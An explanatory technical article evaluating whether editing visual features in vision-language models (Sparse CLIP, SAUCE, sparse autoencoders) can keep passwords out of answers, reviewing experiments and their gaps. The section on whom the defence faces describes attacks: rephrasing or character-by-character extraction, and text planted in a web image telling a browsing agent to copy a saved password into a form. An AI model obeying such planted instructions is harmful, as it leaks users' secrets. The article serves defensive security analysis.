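# Suppressing Sensitive Concepts in Vision-Language Models by Editing Visual Features, and Whether It Works as a Security Measure

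## How does a vision-language model represent a password, and what would it mean to block it?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes in images and text and answers in text. People give these models screenshots, scanned documents and photos, some of which contain information that should not appear in an answer, such as a password on a login page, a card number or a home address. One proposed protection is to edit the model's internal representation of the image. The model turns the image into long lists of numbers, and certain patterns in those numbers, called features, tend to be active when a certain concept is in the picture. Changing the strength of a feature while the model runs is called steering. Suppression is steering that aims to keep a concept out of the answer. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly from Meta, gives "password" as an example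 of a concept one might suppress for security.

What editing visual features can achieve depends on how the model represents the password when the edit is made, so it helps to trace a password through the model.

### From screenshot to answer

Take a screenshot of a login page where someone has ticked "show password", so that the field reads Tulip-4471. The model is LLaVA-1.5, an open model whose workings Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, set out step by step. The software crops the screenshot to a square, resizes it and cuts it into 576 patches, a grid of 24 by 24. The grid covers 336 by 336 pixels, so each patch is 14 pixels wide. For an ordinary 1920-by-1080 screen that means shrinking by a factor of about 3.2. Letters that were 16 pixels tall are now 5 pixels tall, and all ten characters of the password fit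 into two or three patches. (If the field sits near the left or right edge of the screen, the crop removes it altogether.)

The vision encoder then turns each patch into a vector. It mixes information between patches, so the vector for the patch showing "Tulip" can also carry information about the form around it. A small network called the adapter converts each vector into an image token, which is a vector in the format the language backbone takes as input. In the first LLaVA, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* introduced in 2023, the adapter was a single matrix. The software places the 576 image tokens, $E_A$, in front of the vectors for the user's question, $E_T$. The language backbone receives the joined sequence $X = [E_A; E_T]$ and writes its answer one token at a time.

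The vision encoder in LLaVA is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP consists of an image network and a text network, each of which ends in one summary vector. For a batch of $N$ pairs, training computes the similarity of every image $I_i$ with every text $T_j$,

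$$s_{ij} = e^{t}\, I_i \cdot T_j,$$

where the vectors have length one and $t$ is a learned scale. It then raises the $N$ entries that belong to true pairs and lowers the other $N^2 - N$. The loss is the average of two cross-entropies, one for picking the right text for each image and one for picking the right image for each text. Images therefore end up close to the words that people use alongside them, which is why one can type "password" into the text network and look for matching directions on the image side. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP also learned some optical character recognition (OCR), the reading of printed text, along the way. Still, few captions spell out a random ten-character string, and the training objective does not directly require such a string to survive.

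Later stages of the model cannot leak information that the encoder has lost. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) built 210 models from 70 encoders and three language backbones. They make the general point that the encoder determines which visual information reaches the backbone.

Blocking the information that does get through depends on which image tokens are edited. Neo and colleagues replaced selected image tokens in LLaVA-1.5 with an average token and checked whether the model still mentioned an object it had described correctly before. Replacing only the tokens at the object's own position, about 13, removed the object from 33% of descriptions. Also replacing the immediately neighbouring tokens, about 33 in all, raised that to 72%. These were ordinary objects in photographs, each taking up 2 to 4%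 of the image. Information about a password might well spread into neighbouring tokens in the same way, but the experiment did not include text.

Information also moves within the backbone. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) zeroed all the image tokens of a later model, LLaVA-NeXT, at successive layers. Doing this in the early layers ruined the model's descriptions, but after layer 12 it hardly affected their coherence. They conclude that the image information has passed into the text tokens by then, so an edit to the image tokens comes too late. Coherence is a rough measure, though, because a fluent description can be wrong.

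Copying out characters seems to work differently. In *From Retrieval to Recognition*, Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the components that move information between positions. As a model transcribes, certain heads repeatedly attend to the image patches that hold the next characters. To test what these heads carry, the researchers took pairs of images that differed in one character and swapped only the content that the heads fetched from that character's patches. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the swap shifted the model's output towards the other character by 4.5 logits (the raw scores used to choose each token), compared with 0.7 for random heads from the same layers. So the exact characters can stay in the image tokens until the model writes them, even if the gist of the picture has moved to other positions much earlier.

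### More than one way in

LLaVA-1.5 is an old, simple model. In many current models, the password can reach the backbone by several routes. The models in *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) cut a large image into as many as 12 tiles of 384 by 384 pixels and add a thumbnail of the whole image. Each tile yields 729 vectors, which the model compresses to 243. If the thumbnail is processed like a tile, a screenshot that uses all 12 tiles becomes 3,159 image tokens. The password appears at readable size in one tile and again, tiny, in the thumbnail.

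Qwen3-VL, a family of open models, takes vectors from several layers of the vision encoder and injects them at several layers of the backbone, a design called DeepStack (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). Editing only the encoder's final output therefore leaves the other injected vectors unchanged. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows that what these other vectors carry differs between models. In the original DeepStack, they carry crops at twice the linear resolution of the main view, so small print could be legible only there. In Qwen3-VL, they carry the same grid of patches from other depths of the encoder.

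Most current models still have a vision encoder, but some do not, and a defence built and tested at the encoder's output does not carry over to those. Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* describes a model that replaces the encoder with one matrix multiplication, a positional embedding and some normalisation, and leaves the visual work to the backbone. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, trained matched models with and without an encoder and found that the early layers of the backbone take over the encoder's job when it is absent.

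### Why one unit mixes several concepts

A vision-language model usually has no neuron dedicated to passwords that could be switched off to hide them. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a single CLIP neuron that responds to both cellphones and rulers. Switching off a neuron like that to hide one concept would damage the other.

The usual explanation is superposition, an idea that *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) worked out on very small networks, for instance one that had to store five features in two dimensions. Suppose an internal vector $h$ is a weighted sum of feature directions,

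$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d,$$

where $f_i$ says how strongly feature $i$ is present and $w_i$ is its direction. If there are more features than dimensions, the directions cannot all be perpendicular, so some overlap. Reading off one feature then also picks up a little of its neighbours. A network can live with this interference when features are sparse, meaning that only a few are present at any one time. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, add a caution: mixed neurons also arise without any superposition, when perpendicular feature directions merely sit at an angle to the neurons.

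A sparse autoencoder is a tool for recovering the features. It is a small extra network, trained on the vectors of a finished model, that rewrites each vector as a few active features out of many and then rebuilds the vector from them. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use this standard form on CLIP. Encoding a vector $x$ gives

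$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Decoding gives

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}},$$

and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1 .$$

The loss has one term that penalizes reconstruction error and another that penalizes using too many features, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. The autoencoder is trained without concept labels. A person or another model names each feature afterwards by examining the images that activate it most strongly, so the label "password feature" is an interpretation of those images.

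Accurately naming a feature also doesn't guarantee that editing it will control the model's behavior. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports that only 10 to 15% of the features in CLIP's deeper layers are steerable.

### Three edits, with numbers

Most suppression experiments use one of three edits. The simplest sets a feature to zero. Qin and colleagues do this with an encoder that they trained to be sparse from the start, which spares them the separate autoencoder. With an ordinary encoder, Stevens and colleagues encode the vector, change the feature, decode, and then add back the error $x - \hat{x}$, the part that the autoencoder failed to rebuild. Written out, everything except the edited feature cancels:

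$$x' = x + (f'_k - f_k)\, d_k ,$$

where $f_k$ is the old strength of feature $k$, $f'_k$ the new one and $d_k$ its direction. Adding the error back protects the rest of the image. It also means that any part of the password which the autoencoder missed passes straight through.

A harsher edit makes the feature negative. Multiplying its strength by a negative number changes only the patches where the feature is active. Fixing the strength at a negative value in every patch, as *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* does with LLaVA, also changes patches that don't show the concept.

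The remaining edit projects out a direction and needs no autoencoder. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, compared a model's internal vectors for photographs with those for the same photographs after the text had gone from them. From the differences they computed the main directions $p_1, \dots, p_N$ along which text changes the vectors, and they subtracted those directions while the model ran:

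$$h' = h - \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{N} (h \cdot p_i)\, p_i .$$

With $\alpha = 1$ nothing along those directions remains.

A made-up example shows how the three differ. A two-dimensional vector holds three features: "password field" with direction (1, 0), "login page" with direction (0.6, 0.8) and "search box" with direction (−0.6, 0.8). Their strengths in our screenshot are 3, 2 and 0, so the vector is 3·(1, 0) + 2·(0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 1.6). The last three columns give the dot product with each direction, which is the simplest way for a later layer to detect a feature.

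| Edit to "password field" | Vector | Password field | Login page | Search box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4.2, 1.6) | 4.2 | 3.8 | −1.24 |
| Set to zero | (1.2, 1.6) | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.56 |
| Multiply by −1 | (−1.8, 1.6) | −1.8 | 0.2 | 2.36 |
| Project out | (0, 1.6) | 0 | 1.28 | 1.28 |

Setting the feature to zero yields exactly the vector of a login page with no password on it. This is the ideal result, but it depends on the autoencoder correctly estimating the password's strength as 3. If it had estimated 2, one unit would have remained. Projection needs no such estimate and always leaves zero along the password direction, but it also removes part of "login page", leaving the "login page" and "search box" readings equal. Multiplying the feature by −1 overshoots, nearly eliminating "login page" and making "search box" the strongest reading, so a model might well describe a search box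 that was never on the screen.

### Four meanings of "blocked"

Suppose that after the edit, someone asks the model what the screenshot shows, and it describes a login page without mentioning the password. The edit has met one goal, which is to stop the model from naming the password. Naming a concept means saying that the image contains it. This is the easiest behavior to test, because the tester only has to look for a word in the answer.

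A different goal is to stop the model from transcribing the password, which means writing out its exact characters, here Tulip-4471. A model can meet the naming goal but fail this one if it never uses the word "password" yet lists the string when a user asks for all the text on the page. It can also fail in part. If it gets eight of the ten characters right and an attacker knows which two are missing, about 9,000 combinations of keyboard characters remain, few enough for a computer to try them all.

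Some evidence exists on how separate the two abilities are, though it comes from general text and objects rather than passwords. Huangfu and colleagues disabled the heads used for both transcription and copying ordinary text, and the model's answers about whether an object was present got no worse than when they disabled random heads, which suggests separate machinery. But *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) finds, in four models, that text-reading heads can also put the content of non-text image tokens into words, and that the tokens they read from affect the model's descriptions. The separation is therefore partial at best, and success on either goal is weak evidence of success on the other.

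A model that neither names nor transcribes a password may still act on it or reveal facts about it. It might confirm that the password contains the owner's birth year, or say whether it matches the one on a sticky note. A model that operates a browser might type the password into another site. *Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026) describes recent research as gradually separating the reading of text in an image from the influence of that text on later reasoning. A model may also guess the password from context, such as a note beside the screen that reads "usual one, new year", even though the edit has wiped the password field.

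The strictest goal is that nobody inspecting the model's internal vectors after the edit can work out what the password was, or that there was one. The model's answers are very weak evidence of whether an edit meets this goal, because information can be read from the vectors directly. Rajaram and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on the averaged image tokens of LLaVA-NeXT and recovered the main subject of ordinary photographs about as well as dedicated image classifiers do, without the model generating any text. A failed attempt at recovery is also weak evidence, since the result depends on the method used. Shi and colleagues give an example in which two sparse features share one dimension. Every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, while a decoder with a single ReLU step recovers nearly all of it when the features are rare enough. Someone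 who tried only linear decoders would wrongly conclude that much of the information was gone.

### Whom the defence may face

An ordinary user asks for a summary of a page and isn't looking for the password on it. The risk is that the model includes the password in its answer, and that the answer ends up in an email or a log. It may be enough here for the model not to mention or transcribe the password, and an edit that works most of the time has some value.

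A user who wants the secret will rephrase the question, ask for one character at a time, or request the text backwards or in translation. Often this user uploaded the image and can already read the password in it, so there is nothing to protect. The defence matters when the model has access to images that the user does not, such as when an assistant searches a company's files or an agent watches someone else's screen. A user who also knows which feature the operator suppresses, and designs requests or images to get around the suppression, is an adaptive attacker.

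The image's author may be yet another person. Steinberg and Gal point to text that attackers place in pictures to hijack a model, which is a particular danger for models that browse the web or control machines. A hostile web page could carry an instruction to copy a saved password into a form. The attacker never sees the model's answer and doesn't need to, because the model's action causes the damage. An image's author also controls fonts, colours and layout, and so has some influence over whether the feature activates.

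The last case is a person who has the model's weights or internal data, and the edited model's answers don't show whether the password is safe from them. These edits run alongside the model without changing its weights, so anyone with a copy can run it without the edit and ask for the password. If the edit was made before the image tokens were stored, someone who has only those tokens can't bypass the edit this way, but can still search them for traces of the password.

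## What did the published password demonstration show?

Qin and colleagues give one example, in a figure, to support the idea of hiding passwords. They asked a vision-language model "What's in the picture?" and zeroed the features that respond most strongly to the word "password". They don't report a leak rate, trials with different passwords or tests against an attacker. In their abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, they call the steering model a proof of concept, which roughly matches this evidence.

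Most of the paper is about the vision encoder used in the password example, a version of CLIP whose features people can name. The paper also reports a much larger steering experiment on 50,000 photographs of ordinary objects. The password example itself contains so little that anyone judging it has to rely on these two parts.

### Training CLIP to be sparse

An ordinary CLIP model summarizes an image as a vector in which nearly every number is nonzero. Qin and colleagues added a ReLU after the final layer, so that the output has no negative numbers, and widened the output from 768 numbers to 55,296. This 72-fold increase was the largest that fit in their GPUs' memory. They kept CLIP's training objective.

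Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* why banning negative numbers turns most of the others into zeros. Suppose two unrelated images have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their dot product is 1 − 1 = 0, so they count as unrelated, even though the first feature is equally strong in both. Without negative numbers, the products can't cancel, so two images have a similarity of zero only if they share no active features. As training pushes down the similarity of mismatched pairs, each image loses the features that don't belong to it. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, which used images without captions, about 90% of the numbers for each image were zero.

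The ReLU can also help individual features correspond to concepts. CLIP's usual loss depends only on dot products, which don't change if all the vectors are rotated together. Any rotated version of a trained CLIP is therefore an equally good solution, and nothing in that loss makes a concept line up with one particular number in the vector. The ReLU rules out most rotations because they would create negative numbers.

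In trial runs on 15 million image-text pairs, the two changes worked only in combination. Widening the output without adding the ReLU did not improve accuracy, and adding the ReLU without widening the output lowered it. Qin and colleagues trained the full-size model on 2.2 billion pairs. For steering, they chose a version they call Sparse+, in which about 0.47% of the features, or around 260 out of 55,296, are active for a typical image.

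Sparsity barely reduced accuracy on simple tasks. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, Sparse+ picks the right label 77.0% of the time, against 78.0% for ordinary CLIP. The gap is wider for finding the right caption for a picture, at 57.0% against 62.7%. Qin and colleagues suspect that their sparse models focus on the dominant subject of an image, while captions often mention several things. If so, suppressing passwords would be difficult, because a password is hardly ever the dominant subject of a screenshot, and suppressing a feature that barely reacts to a small text field changes little.

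The method also can't be applied directly to models people already use. Qin and colleagues trained their encoder from scratch, then trained an adapter and a backbone to work with it. They note that their findings about its sparse features do not directly transfer to existing CLIP models.

### Getting from a word to a feature

The image network and the text network share the same 55,296 features, so a word and a picture can activate the same one. Qin and colleagues used this to name features. They collected 98,619 words from WordNet, a dictionary database, and from a list of common English words. They ran these words through the text network and recorded which ones activated each feature most, then did the same with 80,000 web images and the image network. For most features, the top words and the top images were about the same thing.

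The feature names are approximate, though. One feature responds most to the word "conjunctivitis", but pictures of eye make-up also activate it. The "British" feature responds to currency, buildings and food in images, but its top words are mostly names of cities. Features can also change completely during training. The "David Beckham" feature responded first to goatees, then to Ryan Gosling, and finally to Beckham. An operator who retrains the encoder would therefore have to choose the features again.

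To steer the model, the operator reverses the naming process, starting with a word and taking the features it activates most. The strongest feature for "password" may not have "password" as its own top word. There are 98,619 words and only 55,296 features, so many words must share a feature, and "password" could plausibly share one with "login" or "passcode". Suppressing that feature would then affect those concepts too.

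### The password example

Qin and colleagues built a small vision-language model to steer. Its vision encoder is Sparse+, and its language backbone is Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. They first trained the two-layer adapter that connects the encoder to the backbone, then trained the adapter and backbone together on 2.5 million questions and answers about images from the training data for *PerceptionLM* (2025), an open vision-language model from Meta.

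The edit changes the sparse features directly, between the encoder and the adapter. Because no autoencoder is involved, there is no reconstruction error that could pass a missed part of the password to the adapter. But if the edited feature is inactive on a given screenshot, its strength is already zero and the edit does nothing. The few hundred other active features all reach the adapter unchanged.

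For the examples in the figure, Qin and colleagues used a strength of 0.0 to suppress a concept and 2.0 to boost one, as when they changed a dog to a cat in the model's answer. They chose to edit only one or two features. They do not specify whether the backbone receives one sparse vector for the whole image or one for each patch, although this affects how much printed text could reach the backbone.

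The example tests whether the model mentions the password. Qin and colleagues did not report asking it to type out the password or list all the text in the image. They also gave no baseline for how often the unedited model mentions the password when asked this question, so one can't tell how much the edit contributed to the result. Even if they had chosen the image at random rather than as an illustration, one success in one attempt would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of only 5%.

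### Steering on 50,000 photographs

The measured experiment used ordinary objects. Related work includes *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, which suppressed features to keep printed words from misleading CLIP, among other tasks. Qin and colleagues made two edits for each of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. They zeroed the K features that responded most to the true label, and they set the top K features for another, randomly drawn label to a chosen steering strength. For a photograph of a beagle, the edits might remove "beagle" and insert "teapot". The prompt was "What's the main subject in this image? Your answer needs to be short".

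They scored each answer by its cosine similarity to the true label and to the inserted one, using Sentence-BERT, a network that gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. As they edited more features and raised the steering strength, the answers became less similar to the true label and more similar to the inserted one. At high strengths, editing more features also sharply increased the risk of corrupting the model, which then produced abnormally long answers. The best compromise was a strength of 2.0 with one or two features.

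Qin and colleagues conclude that zeroing the top features effectively removes a concept from the answers. Their experiment can't establish this, because every image received both the zeroing and the insertion of another label. A model that has just received a strong "teapot" signal may well answer "teapot" whether or not any trace of "beagle" remains. The movement away from the true label also grew with the steering strength. That strength applies only to the inserted label, and the zeroing was the same in every run, so the insertion must cause at least part of the effect.

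Zeroing a feature that was not active changes nothing, but setting a feature to 2.0 changes the vector for almost any image. The insertion could therefore have pulled the answer away from the true label even when the suppression missed its target. A password filter would normally have no rival concept to insert, so it would depend entirely on the zeroing, which Qin and colleagues did not measure separately. They could have done so by running the same 50,000 images with the zeroing alone.

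Average similarity is a poor measure of leaks in any case. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an answer naming the true label scores 0.9 and any other answer scores 0.2. If the model still names the label for one image in ten, the average is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27. That is close to the 0.2 that complete removal would give, yet on 50,000 images it means 5,000 failures. The average is fine for judging whether a description has drifted from "beagle" to "teapot", but an operator protecting passwords needs to know the number of failures.

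The corruption measure is also limited, because it counts only abnormally long answers and so misses false answers that are short and fluent. Qin and colleagues report no scores for the edited model on other tasks, so the experiment does not directly measure what else an edit to one or two features might break.

### Does the "password" feature contain the password?

For the security application, the feature has to respond to images that show a password, even when nothing labels it as one, and not just to the word "password". To stop the model from transcribing the password, the feature would also have to encode the characters themselves, so that removing the feature removes them. Qin and colleagues demonstrate neither of these for passwords, and their other examples suggest a different interpretation.

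Their "dog" and "cat" features respond to photographs and logos, but also to the written words. A "password" feature in the same encoder probably responds to the printed word "Password" as well. This is an inference, but it is more plausible because passwords, unlike dogs, have no typical appearance. A reader can tell that Tulip-4471 is a password only from the label next to it or the form around it. CLIP can therefore learn from its training captions and images what login pages look like and how the word "password" is spelled, but it can hardly learn what a secret looks like.

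Research on other versions of CLIP supports the idea that some features track printed words. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, broke down the attention heads of five CLIP models into features. Some respond to objects, such as mallards or film cameras, while others respond to images that share only similar lettering, such as "Tamron" and "Tabor". A password feature that responds to lettering might also respond to "passport". Qin and colleagues report that their encoder's features score higher than those of existing sparse autoencoders on Clarity, a measure of how much the images that activate a feature resemble one another. But Liu and colleagues found that lettering features tend to score low on this measure, so a good average over all features is weak evidence about one that may depend on a printed word.

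If the feature tracks the label, it will produce both false positives and false negatives. A "Forgot password?" link would activate it with no secret on the page, while a sticky note showing only the password Tulip-4471 might not. One could check this by taking a screenshot with a visible password, erasing first the label and then the string, and seeing which erasure weakens the feature. Qin and colleagues report no such comparison.

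The characters could survive the edit only if the encoder captured them. The test model's score of 48.5 on TextVQA is decent evidence that it can read, because the test asks questions about photographs that can be answered only by reading the text in them. The model with the ordinary CLIP encoder scored 48.9, so the sparse features carry printed text about as well as dense ones. *Towards VQA Models That Can Read* (2019), which introduced the test, reported scores of 8.09% for a system that saw only the questions and 85.01% for people. The answer to one question is a licence number, "cu58 ckk", which is similar to a password.

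However, the TextVQA score is limited evidence of how well the test model reads unfamiliar strings. Most answers in TextVQA are one or two words long, and many are brand names or cities. According to *Towards VQA Models That Can Read*, a system restricted to the 8,000 most common answers could reach 48.46% if it always picked the right one, so a model could score 48.5 and still be bad at unfamiliar strings. The test model also reads text poorly by the standards of its time. The 8-billion-parameter model in *PerceptionLM* scored 86.5, so a better model might easily read a password that the test model fails to copy.

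Ordinary CLIP does retain unfamiliar strings, at least short ones. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, made pictures of 20,000 nonsense strings, each with three to eight random letters. CLIP's summary vector for a picture was enough to pick out the right string from all 20,000 in 61.77% of cases, compared with 76.38% for real words. The strings were shorter than Tulip-4471 and contained no digits, but they almost certainly never appeared in the natural images CLIP was trained on. Materzyńska and colleagues also separated the directions that hold spelling from those that hold an image's visual content, so an edit to one can leave much of the other intact.

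In Sparse CLIP, the spelling of a password would have to pass through the 55,296 features. There are about 6 × 10¹⁹ possible ten-character strings on a standard keyboard, so the encoder can't have a feature for each. If Tulip-4471 reaches the backbone at all, it most likely does so as a combination of many features that respond to letters, fragments of words or digits. This too is an inference, since Qin and colleagues did not trace how their model recognizes text. If it is correct, setting to zero one or two features that respond to the word "password" would leave almost all of that combination in place.

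## How completely can visual features for ordinary objects be suppressed?

Qin and colleagues did not measure suppression by itself. Other researchers have, but only for ordinary things such as birds, boats and colours. In *SAUCE*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2025) tried to suppress 60 concepts in two open vision-language models. When the concept was an object or a sport, LLaVA-1.5 still mentioned it in 13.7% of its descriptions and Llama 3.2 in 6.2%. None of the 60 concepts was a password or other text.

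### How SAUCE hides a concept

SAUCE places a sparse autoencoder at the second-to-last layer of the vision encoder and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Li and colleagues did this with LLaVA-1.5-7B and with Meta's Llama 3.2 11B Vision, which has a larger encoder. The autoencoder has 64 features for each dimension of its input, which makes 65,536 features for LLaVA and 81,920 for Llama. Training it on ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs took 54 hours on one GPU for LLaVA and 72 hours for Llama.

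The researchers trained on only the last image token of each photograph because they wanted features that describe the image as a whole. This suits ImageNet, where one object often fills the frame, but it looks less suitable for a password that covers two or three patches of a screenshot.

The operator then has to find the features that belong to a concept, say "bird". Where Qin and colleagues needed only a word, SAUCE needs example images, and Li and colleagues collected 200 for each concept. They computed the average strength $\mu_i$ of each feature on images with birds and on images without. A feature's score is the difference between its share of all activity in the two groups:

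$$S_i = \frac{\mu_i^{\text{bird}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{bird}}} - \frac{\mu_i^{\text{other}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{other}}} .$$

The original formula also adds a tiny constant to each denominator to avoid division by zero. Suppose a feature accounts for 3% of the activity on bird photographs and 0.2% on the others. Its score is 0.028, which is high when the total is split among 65,536 features. But a feature for something that often appears alongside birds, such as twigs, could also score high. Likewise, a feature for login buttons could score high for "password".

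While the model runs, SAUCE multiplies the highest-scoring features by −0.5, so a strength of 4 becomes −2 and an inactive feature stays at 0. The supplement to the conference version of *SAUCE* (2025) presents −0.5 as a compromise between hiding the concept and keeping the model's other abilities.

Finally, the decoder rebuilds the vector from the edited features and passes it to the next layer. Unlike the edit by Stevens and colleagues, SAUCE as Li and colleagues describe it does not add back what the autoencoder failed to rebuild. This removes one way for the concept to get through, but the model also loses every other detail that the autoencoder missed. Those details could include the exact characters of a password, which would then disappear even though no one had found a feature for them.

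### How often it worked

The 60 concepts are 20 objects (including cats, boats, envelopes and songbirds called bulbuls), 10 sports, 10 colours, 10 emotions and 10 materials. Li and colleagues tested each on 50 new images. They asked the edited model for a detailed description and had GPT-4o check whether it mentioned the concept. They also asked the edited model about the concept directly, using yes/no questions for objects, such as whether the image contains a boat.

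To see what else the edit had damaged, they measured how well the model still recognised other concepts of the same kind and of different kinds. They also ran MME, a general test of vision-language models.

| Model and concepts | Hidden in descriptions | Hidden in direct questions | Same kind kept | Other kinds kept | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, objects and sports | 86.3% | 91.5% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 90.1% |
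| LLaVA-1.5, colours, emotions, materials | 83.1% | 87.4% | 82.7% | 83.4% | 85.2% |
| Llama 3.2, objects and sports | 93.8% | 94.1% | 92.7% | 93.5% | 91.0% |
| Llama 3.2, colours, emotions, materials | 86.3% | 90.5% | 84.2% | 86.5% | 90.7% |

SAUCE hid concepts more often than any of the four weight-editing methods that Li and colleagues compared it with. The best of these four hid objects and sports in 74.6% of LLaVA's descriptions. Averaged over both models and all kinds of concept, SAUCE beat the next-best method by 18.04 percentage points.

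These detailed results come from a preprint by Li and colleagues, which Jiahui Geng withdrew four days after its submission in March 2025. Geng and Li (2025) later published the work at ICCV, a computer vision conference, with the same 18.04% claim.

A bigger problem is that the comparison has no row for the unedited models. If the edited LLaVA describes a bulbul as "a small bird", that counts as a success for the edit, even though the unedited model might have written the same thing. So part of the 86.3% could have occurred without the edit. The yes/no questions have a similar weakness, because a model that answered "no" to everything would score 100%. The scores for retained abilities make it unlikely that the edited models do this, but they don't rule out a general increase in "no" answers.

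The missing row also makes it hard to tell how much ability the model retained. After LLaVA lost one object or sport, it still got 90.6% of the others right, but it may have already been getting some of the remaining 9.4% wrong before the edit. For MME, the researchers report only an overall score, which doesn't show whether the edited model reads text as well as before. That ability matters most for using SAUCE on screenshots.

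### Several concepts, other models, another language

A company would probably want to hide card numbers and addresses as well as passwords. Encouragingly, Li and colleagues hid several concepts in LLaVA-1.5 at once, without retraining, and saw no overall decline as they added more. For colours, emotions and materials, the model's other abilities did decline, but by no more than 5%.

The autoencoder worked in another model only when the vision encoder was the same. LLaVA-1.5-13B has a larger language backbone than the 7B version but an identical encoder. The 7B model's autoencoder hid objects and sports in 84.3% of the 13B model's descriptions, almost as often as in the 7B model. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, which takes in four times as many pixels, the figure fell to 59.0%. The autoencoder also badly damaged that model's other abilities. Recognition of other concepts of the same kind dropped to 51.8%,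 and the MME score to 40.7%.

An operator who upgrades the vision encoder should therefore expect to train a new autoencoder. This is a particular problem for password protection, because operators often move to a higher-resolution model to read small print.

Li and colleagues also tried two changes that had revived supposedly deleted knowledge in earlier work on language models. They translated the questions into Chinese and compressed the model to 4 bits per weight. In these tests, on LLaVA-1.5 with objects and sports, the share of direct questions in which the object stayed hidden fell by about 5% for SAUCE and by more than 10% for two of the rival methods. Neither change was designed to defeat SAUCE, so the small drop is only weak evidence of how well it would resist a determined attacker.

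LLaVA's vision encoder never receives the question, so the backbone got the same edited image tokens when the question was translated. If the model answers "no" to a question about a boat in English and "yes" in Chinese, the most likely explanation is that those tokens still contained enough information to recognise the boat. Alternatively, the model may answer "yes" more often in Chinese, whatever the picture shows. Asking about absent objects in both languages would show which explanation is right, but Li and colleagues don't report doing this.

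### When a bird becomes a cat

GPT-4o checked only whether the concept was missing from the description, not whether the rest was true. In the examples that Li and colleagues print, the rest is often false.

LLaVA first described one photograph as a small bird with a red head on a tree branch. With "bird" suppressed, the model described a large red and black cat. With "green" suppressed, the tree in the description became yellow, and the bird lost its red head and became brown and white. In its descriptions of other pictures, a wooden boat became plastic, and a volleyball player stood on a tennis court holding a tennis ball. The researchers count the change from bird to cat as a success under their measure.

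The strength of the edit may affect whether the model misnames an object or leaves it out. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues set the "knife" feature in LLaVA-1.5 to increasingly negative values in every patch of a photograph of knives and strawberries on a cutting board. At first the model called the knives wooden utensils. At more negative values it left them out, but still described the board and the strawberries correctly. Similarly, the model called a laptop in another photograph a computer monitor before it stopped mentioning it.

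Stronger suppression thus turned a false answer into an omission in both pictures. The paper shows no other examples of suppression. In its quantitative experiment, which tested insertion, the researchers set a feature to 100, asked for a one-word answer, and found that the word moved closer to the feature's concept.

Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, later measured the problem. They tested Pach and colleagues' method on 100 photographs of everyday scenes, in which the object to be removed filled 2 to 30% of the picture. A language model judged whether the new description still mentioned the object and, if not, whether it contained new details absent from the photograph.

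The researchers restricted the edit to the patches showing the object. They also tried their own method, which trains the adapter so that the image tokens fit the features of an existing autoencoder for text. It then subtracts the object's feature from its patches inside the language backbone, Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B.

| Edit | Object still mentioned | Object gone, false details added | Object gone, nothing false added |
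|---|---|---|---|
| Pach and colleagues' method, all patches | 5 | 84 | 11 |
| The same, object's patches only | 53 | 23 | 24 |
| Kravets and colleagues' method | 4 | 49 | 47 |

Pach and colleagues' method suppressed the object 95% of the time, but 84 of every 95 successes came with invented details. Confining the edit to the object's own patches made invented details less common, but suppression then failed in more than half of the photographs.

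Kravets and colleagues' method did much better, but about half of its successes were partly false. It worked this well only with DINOv2, a vision encoder trained on images without captions. When they used it with CLIP, it failed to suppress the object in 78 of the 100 photographs. They also took the object's position from hand-drawn boxes in the dataset, whereas an operator would first have to find the password on the screen.

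Some of the invented details may be unrelated to the missing object. Small models make things up even without edits, and changing every patch of an image is a crude intervention. The comparison doesn't include the same edit with a random feature, which would show how much invention the edit itself causes. For the rest, Kravets and colleagues suggest that subtracting "cat" from the patches where a cat sits on a couch leaves unusual vectors rather than more couch, and the backbone still has to write a coherent description from them. In their example, it described a person in a white shirt and a red scarf.

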